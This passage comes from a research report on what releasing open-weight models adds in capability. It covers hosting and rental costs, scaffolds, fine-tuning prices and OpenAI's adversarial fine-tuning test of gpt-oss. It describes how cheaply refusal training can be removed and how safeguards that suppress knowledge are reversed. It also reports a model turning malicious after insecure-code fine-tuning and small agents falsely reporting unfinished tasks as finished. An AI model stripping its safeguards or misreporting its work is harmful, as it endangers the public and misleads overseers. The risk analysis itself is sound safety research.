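The last row relies on a guess about the mix of tokens and assumes that eight processors would perform as well per processor as SemiAnalysis's setups did. Caching probably explains much of the difference between the last two rows. Lambda used random text, so the server had nothing to reuse, whereas coding agents resend nearly the same context at every step.

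SemiAnalysis's cost figure for that workload is even lower, at $0.10 per million tokens. It assumes a rent of $2.26 per processor-hour, about a quarter of the on-demand median of $9.32, so it applies to a very large buyer. At the median rent, the same throughput costs $0.43 per million tokens. The memory calculation also applies to the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Spheron, another GPU-rental company, says the successor's files are the same size and that it ran on eight B300s.

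### Idle processors

A cluster that costs $0.43 per million tokens at full load costs $4.30 at a tenth of full load, because the rent stays the same while the output falls:

Cost per token = cost per token at full load ÷ share of full load in use

Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, renting an on-demand cluster is cheaper than paying the host only above about 73% of full load, and renting a reserved cluster is cheaper only above about 39%.

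Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured this effect on smaller models. On two H100s, Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million output tokens when one request arrived per second and $0.87 when 25 did. At the slower rate, the GPUs generated only about as many tokens as the requests needed, but the rent was the same. Across three models and two levels of precision, the cost at one request per second was between 17.5 and 36 times the cost at full load. Patil also looked at more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90% take only the model and the number of tokens as inputs, so they in effect assume a fully busy machine.

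Patil calls one request per second near idle, but that rate adds up to 86,400 requests a day, far more than an ordinary person or a small office would send. Such users can rent machines for a few hours and then switch them off. This works well when the requests can wait and run in one batch, but badly for occasional questions, because the user pays while the model starts. Kimi K3 took 13 minutes to start on two H200 servers, and renting eight B300s for that long would cost $16 before the first answer.

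### Savings that organisations have measured

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report by the information company Thomson Reuters, gives the cleanest comparison because it compares the cost of running the same model both ways. The company served GLM-5.2 itself on reserved machines and paid 19.7% less than outside hosts would have charged. It already had a team of up to three dozen engineers and scientists and a training cluster of up to 368 B200s. At that rate, a firm that spends $20,000 a month on hosted tokens would save less than $4,000 a month, which would not pay for an engineer to look after the servers.

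*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a much bigger saving for a high-volume conversational assistant. It puts the annual cost at roughly $6 million through a closed model's API and roughly $200,000 on self-hosted hardware. The second figure leaves out engineering and on-call labour, and the thirtyfold gap comes partly from switching to smaller open models as well as from self-hosting. The paper concludes more cautiously that serving cost falls more than tenfold at that scale.

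The cost comparison is different for small models, because they run on cheap hardware. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested four open-weight models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on gaming cards costing between $500 and $2,000. They report an electricity cost of $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, 40 to 200 times below the price of the cheapest commercial APIs. Adding the price of the card, spread over two years, brings the total to between $0.02 and $0.09. The cheap APIs cost $0.19 to $0.23 when input and output are averaged, so running the models locally is between 2 and 12 times cheaper.

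A $2,000 RTX 5090 breaks even against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano after 292 days at 30 million tokens a day, but takes 24 years at 1 million a day. Long prompts raise the electricity cost to between $0.14 and $0.22 per million tokens at 32,000 tokens of context, which is about the price of the cheap APIs.

### What a host can see and refuse

Using a hosted model involves a third party, which downloading the weights avoids. The customer's prompts pass through the host's machines, and the host decides which models to offer and in what form. Together AI, for instance, lists a 4-bit version of GLM 5.1 and an 8-bit version of Google's Gemma 4. The customer can change the weights only through any fine-tuning service the host sells.

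Hosts' terms differ on how much customer data they keep. Under DeepInfra's *Terms of Service* (October 2026 version), the company deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has processed a request, except for records that the law requires or that it needs to detect or investigate fraud, security incidents or abuse. Under Together AI's May 2026 terms, customers have to turn this protection on in their settings, and it does not cover earlier prompts. Together AI may also monitor use to check that customers are keeping to the agreement.

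DeepInfra bars customers from using its service to store or transmit malware, for any illegal, fraudulent or deceptive purpose, or in weapons systems. It may suspend customers who break these rules. Together AI prohibits obscene material and anything that encourages a crime, and it may cut off a customer to prevent "a credible risk of harm or liability", normally after written notice. It also requires accurate billing details, so it can connect an account to a payment method.

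These clauses allow hosts to act against misuse but don't require them to look for it, and terms of service don't show how often a host has acted. Deleting prompts immediately also limits what a host can notice. A single request for a phishing email may look harmless, and a pattern across hundreds of them is hard to see if the host hasn't kept the earlier ones. It is therefore unclear how well hosts catch misuse.

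The restrictions also affect legitimate users. Together AI's standard terms forbid customers from sending it medical or financial information, or sensitive personal data such as birth dates. Under those terms, a hospital or bank could not send patient or customer records to a model hosted there. A large customer may be able to negotiate a separate contract.

Some benefits of released weights remain when a company other than the developer hosts the model. The developer does not see the prompts, and a customer whose host closes an account or drops the model can find another host or download the weights. Competition can also hold prices down, since anyone can rent processors and undercut an expensive host. Taboga makes this point about DeepSeek R1, whose serving price was limited by the cost of renting hardware. The effect looks weaker so far for Kimi K3. DigitalOcean charges the same price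 as Moonshot, and the licence sets conditions for larger companies that want to sell the model as a service.

### What a rented cluster preserves

Users who run a model on a rented cluster keep most of the advantages of downloading it. They can modify the weights, use the model as much as their budget allows, and keep using an old version for as long as they can rent a suitable machine.

Renting GPUs gives only partial privacy. The cloud company does not receive prompts as a host does, but it controls the physical machine, and the renter relies on its promise not to look inside. Knoop and Holtmann describe rented GPUs as better for privacy than an API, though "with limited guarantees". The company also knows who is paying and how many processors they use, and it can switch them off. Akamai requires a valid credit card linked to the account, according to its price page, *Preisgestaltung für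 Cloud GPU*, and advises new customers who want a GPU to contact its AI team, which can review the account. A renter who wants eight B300s for a day is therefore likely to leave a name, a card number and a usage record with the company, even if no record of the conversation exists.

| | Hosted copy | Rented cluster | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see prompts | The host | The cloud company, if it inspects the machine | The owner |
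| Who can refuse a request | The host | Nobody, though the company can end the rental | Nobody |
| Changing the weights | Only through the host's own service | Yes | Yes |
| Records left with others | Account, payment, sometimes prompts | Account, payment, processor-hours | The hardware purchase |
| Kimi K3, 10 million output tokens | About $580, including input | About $630 to $1,900 | At least $100,000 for the hardware |

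The rental figures assume the speeds in the break-even table, which work out to 8.4 hours with speculative decoding and 25 hours without it. They leave out the time the cluster spends reading prompts or waiting for the agent's tools, so real bills would be higher. The figure for owned hardware comes from the untested proposal for 16 small desktop machines.

### How far compute is still a barrier

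Even if a model needs half a million dollars of hardware, publishing it can matter for ordinary use by people outside companies and governments, because a host's customers need no hardware of their own. Hosting capacity can still run short. Taboga recounts that Moonshot itself had to stop accepting new subscriptions for a time after the release because demand exceeded what its servers could handle.

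People who want privacy or a modified version of the model still have to pay for compute, but renting it costs less than the purchase price of the hardware suggests. A single large project on a rented cluster costs hundreds or a few thousand dollars. That is too much for casual use, but a firm, a university department or a determined individual can easily afford it. Running such a cluster all month costs about $54,000 on demand, so sustained use is still too expensive for one person.

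People whose purposes the hosts forbid face the same prices and also risk exposure. They can use a host and hope nobody notices, or rent processors and leave payment records that investigators could later request. Large-scale misuse of the biggest models would need many processors for a long time, so the cloud company would be more likely to notice it, and NTIA's observation about takedown demands in commercial data centres applies here. Buying their own hardware avoids both kinds of company, but on an ordinary budget it limits them to models that fit on a gaming PC. Some of those models are already quite capable, and this limit matters less each time a better small model is released.

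## Software, tools and skill that the weights do not include

With only a serving engine, the program that loads the weights and runs the calculation, a model can produce text but can't open a file, search the literature or detect that a program has crashed. Producing finished work usually takes a scaffold as well, which gives the model tools and keeps it running through a long task. It also takes the data the task needs, enough tokens to recover from some mistakes, and a person who can set the task and check the result.

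Closed products come with much of the software and tools that released weights lack. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes products such as ChatGPT as compound systems, in which a language model works alongside hidden instructions, filters, web search and other parts that outsiders cannot separate from it. A download contains only the language model. Researchers often want this because they then know which model produced a result, but people who want to use the model for a task have to assemble the other parts themselves.

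### The serving engine

The choice of serving engine can make a large difference to a model's results, even though all engines do roughly the same arithmetic on the same numbers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a comparison in which Pape and colleagues ran one reasoning model on five engines, with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, differed by 16.6 percentage points between the best engine and the worst. The success rate of jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 points. Some of the differences came from default settings that a user could correct, and some from small numerical changes introduced by optimisations for serving many requests quickly.

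Beginners often start with Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs a model with one command. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored ten points lower on GSM8K under Ollama than under the reference software. Beginners have no reference score, so they cannot notice the loss. However, the ranking of models stayed the same in 19 of 20 combinations of software and benchmark.

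Agents are more sensitive to such faults than chat is, because a tool call fails if it doesn't follow an exact format. Moonshot's own service for Kimi K2 made thousands of tool calls without a format error, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer debugged the vLLM engine to try to match that record with the same weights. With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot published a program that anyone can use to check whether a host or private server is running the model properly. Moonshot wrote in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it had learned "the hard way" that releasing a model is "only half the battle". Paying a host does not remove the problem. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts charge similar prices for popular open models but differ in speed and in how much text they accept.

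### What a scaffold does

A scaffold, also called a harness, runs a model in a loop. It sends the model the task and a description of the available tools, such as a command line or a file editor. The model outputs an action, and the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back to the model for the next action. The loop ends when it reaches a limit or the model signals that the task is finished. Several good scaffolds are free, including OpenCode, goose and mini-SWE-agent, so users of open-weight models don't have to write their own.

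The choice of scaffold can greatly change the cost. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested seven scaffolds on the same job in a private GitHub repository, a shared store of code. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit the change, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The team then scored four conditions by inspecting the repository rather than relying on the agent's own account. One of the five models tested was Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model that fits on a single workstation.

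| Scaffold driving Qwen3.6 27B | Tools | Input tokens | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | Command line | 17,416 | 4 of 4 |
| pi | Command line | 25,548 | 4 of 4 |
| Codex | Command line | 83,247 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Code | Command line | 94,572 | 1 of 4 |
| qwen-code | Command line | 306,490 | 4 of 4 |
| Codex | GitHub tool catalogue | 2,418,828 | 4 of 4 |

The most expensive run used 139 times as many input tokens as the cheapest and got the same result. Much of the waste came from repetition. Codex was connected to 44 GitHub tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside services, and it sent all 44 tool descriptions with every request in a run where the model made 108 tool calls. Tau offers only a few basic tools and relies on the model's knowledge of ordinary command-line programs.

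The figure of 139 therefore reflects differences in both the scaffold and the tool catalogue. Among runs that used only the command line, the range was 17.6-fold. Both figures come from one task with one run per configuration. When the team repeated identical configurations, the token count typically varied by a factor of 1.5 and once by 5.4, so the gap is real but its exact size is not reliable. Somebody running the model at home spends time and electricity on these tokens, though caching can avoid some of the rereading.

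Qwen3.6 27B could do the job under every scaffold, which suggests that scaffolds affect cost more than success. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested this by running seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and then repeating every combination unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as repeating the run. Switching the model changed 26%.

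Other researchers have reported much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a gain of 14 to 16 points on the same benchmark when xAI's Grok 4 moved from a public scaffold to the company's own. Chance would not normally produce a gain that large, since ten reruns of one setup on this benchmark differed by up to 6 points. But Liu and Han found that the direction of such effects depends on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the two other scaffolds, apparently because it did not continue answers that hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above one of them on the hardest tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pools many benchmarks, estimates that the choice of model affects scores 5.2 times as much as the choice of scaffold.

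### Small models depend on the scaffold more

Most of that evidence concerns models of 27 billion parameters or more. For models that fit on an ordinary laptop, the scaffold can determine whether any work gets done. Wang and Huang (2026) built Mingbird, a scaffold for models of one to nine billion parameters, and compared it with three existing scaffolds on 18 tasks that each required producing a file. Google's Gemma 4 E2B, with about two billion parameters, scored 0.821 out of 1 with Mingbird and 0.271 with the best of the others. The scores for a 35-billion-parameter model were closer, at 0.941 and 0.896.

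When the small model failed, it was usually because it stopped early, never called a tool, or reported that it had finished when the file did not exist, and seldom because it gave a wrong answer. Mingbird checks the folder and does not accept the task as finished until the file exists and the tests pass. On a separate set of tasks, the score fell from 0.861 to 0.710 when Wang and Huang switched off five of the six interventions of this kind. Adding "check your work" to the prompt did not close the gap between Mingbird and its rivals.

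Mingbird's developers ran these tests themselves, and a later release of their program scored 0.126 lower than the original with the two-billion-parameter model on a subset of nine tasks. But *Harness-Bench* (2026), an independent comparison, found a similar pattern. It ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, and the scores of models with lower averages varied more between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). The relation disappeared when only perfect scores counted, perhaps because weak models rarely earned one in any scaffold.

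### Data and tools

*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) measured how much eight models gain from tools and data outside their weights. It used 25 research questions from biomedical studies published between July and September 2026, after the training data of all the models ended. In one condition, the models had to answer from what they already knew. In the other, they had a command line, Python, literature search and access to public data, with up to 90 minutes to find the right files, analyse them and report a result. An answer passed if its main estimate fell within the published study's 95% confidence interval. Where the study reported only an association, the direction and statistical significance had to match.

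| Model | Passed from memory | Passed with data and tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four closed models, average | 40.4% | 89.4% | 49.0 |
| Four open-weight models, average | 25.7% | 70.0% | 44.3 |
| GLM 5.3 (open) | 26.7% | 81.3% | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 25.3% | 76.0% | 50.7 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro (open) | 26.7% | 66.7% | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (open) | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32.0 |

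Data and tools raised every model's pass rate by 32 to 55 percentage points. Even the weakest open-weight model with tools (56%) beat the strongest closed model without them (51%). Someone who pastes questions into the best chatbot may therefore do worse on this kind of work than someone who connects a modest open model to the right data.

The gain is probably larger here than for biomedical questions in general, because Li and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol to screen out findings that it could predict from the question alone. In the wider pool of 2,131 papers, that model matched the direction and significance of 83% of the positive or negative findings without seeing any data. The comparison also removes data, search and computing together, so it does not show which of them matters most. Each of the 25 tasks is worth 4 points. A pass means that the agent's answer agreed with the published number,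 which an agent can reach by a faulty method.

The researchers also supplied some of the skill by writing a precise question, naming the public data source and building the environment the agent worked in.

Work like this also uses a lot of tokens. The average run on BioStudyBench took between 42 and 117 turns, depending on the model. Alier Forment and colleagues reported using 1.66 billion input tokens, 97% of them cached, and 3.8 million output tokens to build and analyse their project with Claude Code over eight days. At Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3, that volume would cost about $690. A university department could afford this, but it would be a large expense for a hobbyist. Failed attempts add to the cost, and in the scaffold study the typical failed run used about twice as many tokens as the typical successful one.

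### Who supplies the method

Expertise is harder to measure than data because it is partly the user's own knowledge. In *NIBench*, Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 56 brain-imaging tasks in the same scaffold, each in two versions. One version included a written protocol that named the software, steps and settings. The other removed some of this expertise by giving only the scientific goal, input files and required outputs.

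Withholding the protocol lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.09 for the 11 closed models and by 0.38 for the eight open-weight models, which the team ran on its own machines. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 0.994 to 0.949. The best open-weight score was 0.845 with the protocol and 0.658 without it. Most of the drop came from long chains of steps. The scores of the three best open models fell by 0.61 on multi-step pipelines and by 0.14 on tasks that needed a single tool.

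A neuroimaging researcher can write the protocol or correct the model when it picks the wrong step, and so can get useful work from a fairly small model on a local machine. A person without that training has to rely on the model for the method, and the closed models gave the right one much more often. On this evidence, downloading a small model helps experts more than beginners, and a beginner who can choose is better off with a closed model.

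The main weakness of that inference is model size. The eight open models had about 20 billion to 122 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3 or GLM 5.3, so the 0.38 may reflect their size as much as their openness. Size appears to matter a good deal on BioStudyBench, where GLM 5.3 scored 25 points higher than Qwen3.8 27B and 7 higher than the closed GPT-6 Luna. Zhong and colleagues also ran each model only once per condition, and their scaffold was built on Anthropic's toolkit, which may have favored Claude.

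The study also included no beginners. Experts wrote both versions of every task, and even the shorter version specified the choices that could change the scientific answer, such as the threshold for calling a scan positive. A beginner might not know that such a choice exists, so the loss from missing expertise could be larger than the study shows. But a beginner could also look up a protocol or ask a closed model to write one, which might reduce that loss.

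An expert or a strong closed model can write instructions that many users of a weaker model then reuse. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested "skills", short files of instructions that a scaffold gives to a model, and found that carefully prepared ones raised pass rates by 16.6 points on average. In earlier results from the same benchmark, which *SoK* (2026) reports, files that the models wrote for themselves gave no benefit. With prepared files, however, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 27.7% of tasks, while the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 passed 22.0% without them. Similarly, in NIBench, the open GLM-4.7-Flash scored 0.363 on new tasks with notes drawn from its own attempts and 0.452 with notes drawn from Claude Opus 4.8's attempts.

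Checking the result is harder to delegate to a model. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to judge 36 claims from Alzheimer's research by analysing the patient data. In all 18 runs, the agents' code reproduced the numbers they reported. Yet 27% of their conclusions disagreed with those of the experts, because the agents treated weak evidence as settled or strong evidence as doubtful. In one case, GPT-6 Astra withheld judgement in all three runs although its own confidence interval clearly supported the claim. Somebody who could not weigh the evidence would see working code and correct figures, with no sign of a mistake. Trials with people are needed to measure how far novices get past these obstacles.

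### Why people run models locally, and why they stop

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Many members wanted control. One complained that unannounced changes to a company's API had broken their work, and another used models in therapy and had to keep patients' words on site. Others liked experimenting without paying for each use, or objected to closed models' refusals and used altered models for horror stories and erotic role-play.

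Members described scattered code repositories and complicated installation, and one called the experience "a usability nightmare". They also found open models generally weaker, especially in languages other than English. Running models locally was cheaper than using commercial services in some cases and more expensive in others. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest API. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run continuously at full capacity for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. Members also judged that commercial services were cheaper for very long texts.

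The study explains motives well but gives little evidence of how many people give up. The researchers chose the most heavily discussed threads on a forum for enthusiasts, and someone who failed to install anything in an afternoon probably never posted there. The discussions also end in January 2025, before most of the tools and models in this section existed.

### What has become easy, and what still needs an engineer

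Some of those complaints are out of date. A person with a suitable laptop can now install Ollama, pick a compressed model that fits and start chatting with it soon afterwards, without writing any code. Programs such as FreeToken automatically divide a large model between a PC's two kinds of memory. The programmer Simon Willison used Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop to interpret the raw weights of another neural network, an ability researchers had just demonstrated mainly with GPT-6 Astra. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, the developer Toni Sagrista Selles recalls that earlier models small enough for consumer hardware were not much use for productive work, and credits newer ones with "amazing value".

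Much of this ease comes from volunteers. Lee and colleagues describe forum members who publish compressed versions of new models, test how much quality each version loses, and donate computing time to train larger versions of a promising model. When changes to the software kept breaking old model files, members pushed for a common format, GGUF.

Running the biggest models still takes an engineer, because they have to run across many processors. The user who got Kimi K3 working on two H200 servers had to switch inference engines because of a memory fault and then fix two configuration errors. It also takes skill to connect an agent to an organisation's private data and stop it from damaging anything there.

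Noticing a fault that produces no error message also takes skill. Alier Forment and colleagues accidentally configured their agent's GitHub connection with the name of a password instead of the password itself, so GitHub refused every request. The agent still used its tools, finished part of the job and ran up a normal-looking bill. Only a remark in its closing message revealed the cause. If the researchers had missed it, they would have reported that failed runs wasted over 40% of the money spent with tool catalogues attached, instead of the correct 12.9%.

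AI can now do some of this engineering. The same team, for example, built its test apparatus with Claude Code. A person who can pay for a closed model may therefore be able to use it to set up an open-weight one.

### What the weights change by themselves

For a question that a model can answer in one reply, such as a translation or an explanation, the weights and a working engine are nearly enough, and better weights give better answers. For longer work, the weights and the rest of the system each increase the effect of the other. BioStudyBench tested two open models, and GLM 5.3 passed only 3 points more tasks than Qwen3.8 27B when both answered from memory, but 25 points more when both had data and tools. The same tools raised GLM 5.3's pass rate by 55 points and Qwen3.8 27B's by 32.

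Some parts are easier to get than others. Engines and scaffolds are free and work with many models, and someone who has already set them up can usually switch to a new model in about an hour. A new release therefore lets these people do more almost immediately. It does little at first for someone who has none of the other parts. That person gains most by using a host or a ready-made app, and still needs a way to judge the output.

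In the uplift formula, the scaffold, data and skill belong to the person's resources. These improve over time and can raise the value of weights published long ago. Gemma 4 E2B scored 0.271 in the best of the three older scaffolds, and the same weights scored 0.821 in Mingbird.

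## What it costs to change a released model and what changes

Anyone who has a model's weights can train them further, and for most purposes this now costs between a few dollars and a few thousand. Changing how a model behaves is cheap, but improving a skill the developer has already trained heavily is difficult even with a large budget. Adding knowledge the model lacks requires data that may cost far more than the computing.

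### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning runs examples through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, and the computer has to hold much more than the weights. With Adam, the standard optimizer (the procedure that decides how far to move each weight), a common setup takes 16 bytes per parameter:

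- 2 bytes for the weight the model calculates with, plus 4 for a more precise copy that accumulates the small changes
- 2 bytes for the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that the latest examples call for
- 8 bytes for two running averages of earlier gradients, which Adam uses to steady its steps

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 TB, eight times the 140 GB needed to run it at 16 bits. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB and would be full before processing any text. For Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the same rule gives 44.8 TB, which would take 156 B300s to hold.

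Low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, avoid most of this. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices, each of which turns d_in input numbers into d_out output numbers and so contains d_in × d_out weights. The trainer freezes the matrix and adds two thin ones beside it. One squeezes the input down to r numbers, and the other expands those r numbers to the size of the output. Only the thin matrices change during training:

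Numbers trained = r × (d_in + d_out), in place of d_in × d_out

With d_in and d_out both 8,192 and r = 16, the full matrix has 67,108,864 weights and the adapter has 262,144, or 0.39% as many. Adapters with the same share throughout a 70-billion-parameter model would have about 273 million weights to train. At 16 bytes each, these take 4.4 GB, in addition to 140 GB for the frozen weights. The job fits on two H200s, with room for intermediate results. The finished adapter file is about half a gigabyte.

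Everything an adapter changes in a matrix has to pass through those r numbers, so it cannot store as much new information as full fine-tuning can. For many jobs this doesn't matter. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) describes research from the AI company Thinking Machines, which found that adapters match full fine-tuning if they cover all the model's layers and have more trainable numbers than the dataset has information. Thinking Machines sells adapter training, so it had an interest in that result, but a team at Hugging Face reproduced it with about two thirds of the computing that full fine-tuning used. Adapters do fall short on very large datasets and in continued pretraining, which means resuming the original training on large amounts of raw text.

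### What fine-tuning services charge

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples and pays by the token, without having to manage a cluster. The table shows prices from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* for its service, Tinker, which trains only adapters. The last column is the cost of 50 million training tokens, which Huynh equates to a few passes through 10,000 to 15,000 examples.

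| Model | Parameters | Active parameters | Price per million training tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.74 | $37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $4.10 | $205 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | $4.98 | $249 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $14.58 | $729 |
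| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $1,600 |

The prices for the three largest models are for training texts of up to 256,000 tokens, and the other prices are for shorter texts. Length affects the price, and Qwen3.8-27B costs $7.46 at the longer limit. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 100 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B but costs only about four times as much per token, because Thinking Machines charges for mixture-of-experts models by their active parameters.

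Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026) lists the host Together AI's July rates for adapters as $0.48 per million tokens on models of up to 16 billion parameters and $2.90 on models of 70 to 100 billion. Rates for the biggest families, including Kimi and DeepSeek, range from $3 to $100. Together AI says most jobs have a minimum charge of $4.

Renting a processor directly can be cheaper for small models. Huynh, whose employer rents out GPUs, estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens would cost under $5 on a rented A100, an older data-centre GPU. The estimate assumes working code and no idle hours. A more realistic figure comes from a published Tinker tutorial, in which training Qwen3-8B on 7,244 examples cost about $25, including failed runs. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that succeed, costs more because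 the customer also pays for every token the model generates during training.

Training services have kept up with the growth of open models. Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The largest model it could train then was Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announcement. It can now train one nearly three times as large.

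OpenAI is phasing out new fine-tuning jobs on its closed models, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since July 2, 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been unable to start new jobs, and existing customers lose the option on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model. This removes one alternative to open weights for companies that need a customised model, so releasing the same weights now provides more marginal uplift.

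### Changing how a model behaves

A modifier may want a model to answer in a house style, fill in a form the same way every time, or stop declining certain requests. The model can already do all of these, and training only has to make it do them by default. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A thin wrapper takes few examples to learn, which is why jobs like the $25 tutorial work.

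People with modest skill and money can undo the refusal training in released models.

Developers have tried to make safeguards that survive modification, mostly by training the model to suppress dangerous knowledge it has already learned. These methods leave the knowledge in the weights, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them.

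Cheap changes can also affect more of a model's behavior than intended. The same update describes models that gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. A company that adapts a model for one narrow job therefore has to test it on other things too, and the testing can easily cost more than the training.

### Sharpening a skill: OpenAI's worst-case test

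The most thorough public attempt to make a released model better at dangerous tasks came from its own developer. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how much better at such tasks a capable attacker could make it. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their published models refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker would modify the model first.

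The team imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a GPU budget in the millions of dollars, but who cannot build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the same reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They made one version that almost never refused and kept its general abilities, then trained further versions for biology and for hacking.

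The biology version trained with a web browser on public and internal question sets, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. The hacking version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. It had a command line, security software and a browser, and the team blocked websites that had the solutions.

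They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating known biological threats. The comparison with o3 therefore tested whether a modified gpt-oss would surpass a model that was below that level.

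Modified gpt-oss did not beat o3 overall. On the four main biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on practical know-how that papers tend to leave out, and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but mostly by small margins. Its clearest lead over them was on a new test built from 52 protocols that scientists had used in the laboratory and that could not be found online. Unmodified gpt-oss also had a significant lead over the other open models on that test. Even after targeted training, modified gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

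The hacking results were weaker still. On professional-level challenges that the team had kept out of training, the score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks that required chaining many steps together, every model scored zero without hints. Training on worked examples, or having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most four points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching public source code at home could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would probably be noticed.

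Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and using the browser better. Neither change helped with hacking, since the original model never refused those tasks and the browser was rarely useful. The hacking model failed mostly in ways that had little to do with security, such as misjudging how long commands would take, mishandling its tools, or giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained the original model extensively on general agent work, so more practice on one kind of puzzle changed little. A skill that the developer had neglected might leave more room for improvement, but the study did not test one.

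The team notes that a real attacker might do better, because the team's training data were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and its scaffolds were simple. But the team modified only its own model and gave the other open models no comparable training or tools. Anyone could have improved those models too, so the test probably overstates what gpt-oss added to what was already public. The team concluded that the marginal risk was small, and the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

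### The baseline after August 2025

A finding that a model adds little to what people already have depends on what they had at the time. Every comparison model in the OpenAI study is now old. Moonshot alone has followed Kimi K2 with K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro. Someone who can use one of the newer models gains almost nothing from gpt-oss today, so the study's conclusion about gpt-oss is safer than it was. But that conclusion can't be applied to the newer models, and the hacking results are the most outdated. If gpt-oss was held back by general weakness as an agent, a model that is better at agent work may also be better at hacking without any special training. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

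A second objection is to the method itself. In uplift measurement, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, which is the moving-baseline problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million downloads a month, and a later developer could fairly show that its model was only slightly more dangerous than gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues raise the same objection to their own work. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could bring open models to the High level even if no single release added much risk. They also expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at the same pace.

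### Adding knowledge the model lacks

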